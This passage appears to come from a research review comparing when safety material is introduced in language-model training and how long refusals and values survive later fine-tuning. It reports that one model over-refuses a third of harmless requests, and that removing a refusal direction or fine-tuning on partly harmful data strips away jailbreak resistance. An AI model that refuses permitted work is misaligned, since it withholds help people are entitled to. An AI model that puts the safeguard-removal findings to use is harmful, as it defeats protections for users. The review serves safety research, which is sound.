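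If a model refuses 90% of harmful requests before preference training and 60% after it, its erosion is 30 percentage points. The final refusal rate alone could be misleading, because a model might refuse more requests at the end only because it refused more at the start.

| Set of harmful requests | Erosion after web text | Erosion after safety text |
|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 11.7 points | 8.4 points |
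| BeaverTails | 33.0 points | 27.8 points |
| XSTest, unsafe requests | 51.9 points | 35.7 points |
| Average | 32.2 points | 24.0 points |

The figures are averages over three runs. The safety version still lost about three-quarters as much as the web version. Familiarity with the wording of refusals doesn't seem to explain this partial protection, because the writing about norms contained more explicit refusals and gave no consistent protection.

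The same difference appeared after reinforcement learning on an arithmetic task, finding the greatest common divisor of two numbers, with a reward unrelated to safety. The two versions learned the task about equally well, reaching 59.4% and 58.7% accuracy, but the web version's refusal rate fell by 16.9 points and the safety version's by 6.1.

Lu and colleagues also gave two copies both the safety text and the filtered web text, in opposite orders. Erosion averaged about 21 points when the safety text came last and about 36 when it came first, so another 500 million tokens of pretraining on web text wiped out the benefit. This fits poorly with the idea that pretraining makes safety deep, and the benefit looks more like an effect of recent training.

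The effect also shrank when the safety text made up a smaller share of training. The same 500 million tokens reduced erosion by 9.1 points when added after 49 billion tokens, by 3.0 after 504 billion and by about 0.5 after 4 trillion. These figures use the full sets of requests, including some that overlap with the safety text. The 3.0-point reduction varied so much between runs that the true effect could be zero. In the first case, the safety text was about 1% of pretraining, which for Olmo 3 would be about 59 billion tokens. Olmo 3's midtraining was longer than that, so a company could run a safety stage of this size, but Lu and colleagues didn't test one so large.

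The safety version also refused more harmless requests. A classifier found at most a weak difference in how harmful the two versions' answers were. The lasting effect was mainly a readiness to refuse, which isn't the same as better judgement about harm.

### Values and refusals in persona pretraining

Minder and colleagues found that timing affects values and refusals differently. They trained some models on the first-person reflections throughout pretraining, and another on the same reflections only in midtraining. They matched the text that counted towards the training loss, so their comparison isolates the effect of timing better than most.

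In the 3-billion-parameter models, early reflections reduced risky choices in moral dilemmas by 19 percentage points compared with midtraining alone, but the difference was only about 4 points in the smaller models. The early versions also ranked truthfulness and justice as their highest values, while the midtraining version and the models without reflections ranked learning and creativity highest. But midtraining gave at least as much resistance to jailbreaks as early reflections did.

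The researchers then fine-tuned all the finished assistants on 60,000 examples of chemistry education. The success rate of direct harmful requests rose from about 2% to between 20% and 60%, and early reflections gave no clear protection. The models also followed the written values less well and made risky choices more often, but the versions with early reflections still did better on both measures.

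Staying ahead is only limited evidence of durability, because these versions started ahead and could have kept their lead while losing as many points as the others. The chemistry training also left the models unable to give single-letter answers, so the researchers had to supply the start of each answer to score them.

Another experiment gives better evidence that refusals and values are separate. When the researchers removed a direction linked to refusing from the models' internal activity, resistance to jailbreaks collapsed in every model. The versions with early reflections still made the best choices in the dilemmas, so those choices can't depend entirely on the mechanism for refusing.

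Replay, which mixes old training examples into the new data, protected refusals far better than early reflections did. When the researchers added 3,000 of the original safety examples to the chemistry data, equal to 5% of the number of chemistry examples, harmful requests again succeeded only about 2% of the time in every model. The scores on values mostly recovered too. But replay teaches the behaviour again, so these results don't show that the behaviour would have survived without it.

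The same problem affects *Beyond Safe Data* (2026), which also puts safety reflections into pretraining. Its model almost never complied with harmful requests after harmless fine-tuning. But the researchers had mixed about 30 of each model's post-training examples into the fine-tuning data. They also changed the reflection model's prompt so that its answers would start with a reflection. This may be a practical defence, but the result doesn't show how much safety the pretraining alone would have preserved.

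### Early, middle or late

Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, directly tested the effect of timing. They pretrained 1.7-billion-parameter models on 600 billion tokens, using the same kinds of rewritten text as *Safety Pretraining*. They introduced the safety material at the start, after 20% of pretraining, after 60%, or not at all. Until it was introduced, the models trained only on text already considered safe.

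With ordinary text generation, the models were generally safest when the safety material was introduced after 20% or 60% of pretraining. After fine-tuning on school mathematics, introducing it at about 20% worked best. With a generation procedure called SafeBeam, it was best to include the material from the start. The researchers had inserted a warning tag into harmful pretraining text, and SafeBeam discards partly written answers when the model assigns a high probability to that tag coming next.

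Feng et al. and Minder et al. both cite this work as evidence that starting safety training earlier is better, but its results clearly support that claim only for SafeBeam. Models that started safety training at the beginning of pretraining also saw about two and a half times as much safety material as those that started 60% of the way through. More material didn't consistently make the models safer, so the amount alone can't explain the results, but the experiment doesn't fully separate the effect of amount from that of timing.

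*Alignment Pretraining* also varied the point in training at which the model read documents about well-behaved AI. The table shows how often the finished model made misaligned choices on the article-based questions when its prompt did not describe the assistant.

| When the documents appeared | Base model | Finished assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Throughout pretraining and midtraining | 9.2% | 13.2% |
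| In midtraining only | 6.0% | 24.2% |
| In a final 1 billion tokens | 0.9% | 15.2% |

Adding the documents at the very end worked nearly as well as including them throughout and used about a tenth as many artificial tokens. But misaligned choices rose by 4 points during post-training in the first model, and by 18 and 14 points in the other two. With a prompt closer to the one the base models received, the increases were about 3, 14 and 14 points. Post-training undid the least when exposure started early and continued.

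This comparison doesn't separate the effect of timing from the effect of amount, and the researchers trained each version only once. The two later versions were trained on the same number of artificial tokens but ended up 9 points apart, so either small differences in timing or chance can have a large effect on the result.

These experiments reached different conclusions partly because they measured different things.

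| Experiment | What the researchers measured | Best timing |
|---|---|---|
| Sam and colleagues | Harmful answers after training on mathematics | From about 20% of pretraining onwards |
| Lu and colleagues | Refusals lost in preference training | At the very end |
| Minder and colleagues | Resistance to jailbreaks after post-training | Midtraining was sufficient |
| Minder and colleagues | Choices in moral dilemmas | From the outset |
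| *Alignment Pretraining* | Misaligned choices after post-training | Throughout, with the very end close behind |

The meaning of "early" also varies. Once Sam and colleagues introduced safety material, however early, they kept it in the mix until pretraining ended. Lu and colleagues trained their safety-first model on safety text and then on 500 million tokens of web text alone. Their finding that safety text must come last therefore doesn't contradict the benefits of starting early and continuing. Both results fit the idea that refusals depend on safety text near the end of pretraining, while values may also benefit from a long exposure.

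Documents added late in pretraining had much less effect in a stronger model. In OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, researchers trained a model about the size of o4-mini, a reasoning model, on 340 million tokens of the documents from *Alignment Pretraining*. One version was trained on documents about aligned AI, another on documents about misaligned AI, and a third skipped this stage. All three were then trained to reason, using supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning but no safety training.

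The versions still ranked in the expected order on multiple-choice questions like those in *Alignment Pretraining*, but the gaps were smaller. In more realistic conversations, the aligned and misaligned versions showed no consistent difference, and in tasks with software tools all three did about equally well on average. There may have been too few documents to have a larger effect. If this model's pretraining ran to several trillion tokens, they made up roughly 0.01% of it, a share at which Lu and colleagues found almost no effect. OpenAI suggests that adding the documents earlier in training might have a more lasting effect, but didn't test this.

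### Whether durable safety needs pretraining

Safety taught in post-training can sometimes last too. *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (2026) describes models that went through safety training and then helpfulness training. It measures how much of the safety gain survived:

persistence = (safety after both − safety after helpfulness training alone) / (safety after safety training alone − safety after helpfulness training alone)

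If the three safety scores were 80, 50 and 90, persistence would be (80 − 50)/(90 − 50), or 75%. In the experiments, most of the gain persisted in every model tested. The effects of post-training are therefore not always fragile, and how much of them remains depends on the training that follows.

An extra training stage just before alignment training may make the effects of alignment training last longer. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents about their intended principles before teaching them to follow those principles. *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026) reports an experiment that further trained two 32-billion-parameter models from that work on harmless data. Misaligned behaviour rose back towards the base model's level in both, but this took longer in the model trained on the documents. This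 is one of the few cases in which harmless training moved a disposition back towards its earlier level, though the result comes from a single run.

In *Can Native Safety Travel?*, Shang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model can acquire durable safety without safety pretraining of its own. Their "teacher" was SafeLM, a 1.7-billion-parameter model from *Safety Pretraining*. The "student" was SmolLM2, a model of the same size with ordinary pretraining. They used on-policy distillation, in which the student writes an answer and learns to match the probabilities that the teacher would give to each next token. If p and q are the student's and teacher's probabilities at position l, training lowers

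Σₗ D(pₗ ‖ qₗ)

where D is the KL divergence. Because the student writes the text, the teacher can correct mistakes that would never appear in its own answers. The student also trained on ordinary instructions to preserve its general ability.

The researchers compared this student with two others, one that learned from answers written by SafeLM and one whose teacher had learned safety only in post-training. They then fine-tuned every model on school mathematics.

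| Model | Harmful answers before mathematics training | Harmful answers afterwards | Average score on general ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| SafeLM, after post-training | 0.2% | 0.8% | 27.4% |
| SmolLM2 with ordinary safety post-training | 2.6% | 14.2% | 48.0% |
| Student correcting its own answers, SafeLM as teacher | 0.2% | 5.2% | 48.2% |
| Student learning from SafeLM's answers | 0.3% | 15.5% | 46.5% |
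| Student correcting its own answers, post-trained teacher | 1.8% | 15.8% | 48.1% |

Distillation happens after pretraining, so training at that later stage can make a model's safety fairly durable. The two students distilled from SafeLM are also the clearest evidence that behaviour alone can't show how deep a model's safety training goes. They looked equally safe before the mathematics training, but afterwards one gave harmful answers three times as often as the other.

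But the method worked only with a teacher that had learned safety in pretraining, so a developer without such a model would still have to train one. The student also kept only part of the teacher's durability, and the method helped less in larger models from another family. After mathematics training, the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 gave harmful answers 11.9% of the time with this method and 16.7% with ordinary safety training.

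Some of SafeLM's durability may come from refusing too many requests. Minder and colleagues found that it refused 33% of harmless requests, about twice as many as their own models did. When they gave its base model their own post-training, the rate fell to 17%, but harmful requests succeeded more often. A student could also learn to over-refuse, and a low rate of harmful answers wouldn't reveal it.

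The student's advantage also depended on how much of the later data was harmful. Shang and colleagues replaced some of the mathematics examples with harmful answers and tested the models on a separate set of unsafe questions. With 10% harmful data, the student gave harmful answers 51% of the time, compared with 57% for the model with ordinary safety training. At 20% and above, the two gave harmful answers about equally often, while SafeLM was still much safer.

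Behaviour taught early seems to survive later training on unrelated data better than later training on data that teach the opposite. In Baines and colleagues' dispatching job, the mix of fine-tuning examples affected the models' choices more than even large changes in the amount of midtraining did.

Distillation can also pass on a teacher model's lack of knowledge. Shang and colleagues used a model from *Deep Ignorance*, pretrained without hazardous biology, to teach a model that knew the subject. After training on mathematics, the student's biology score rose only from 31.3% to 32.0%, while the score of a model treated with a standard unlearning method rose from 28.1% to 36.3%. Unlearning therefore probably masked some of the knowledge, as O'Brien and colleagues found with circuit breaking. The distilled student may have lost more of what it knew, but only a savings test could show that.
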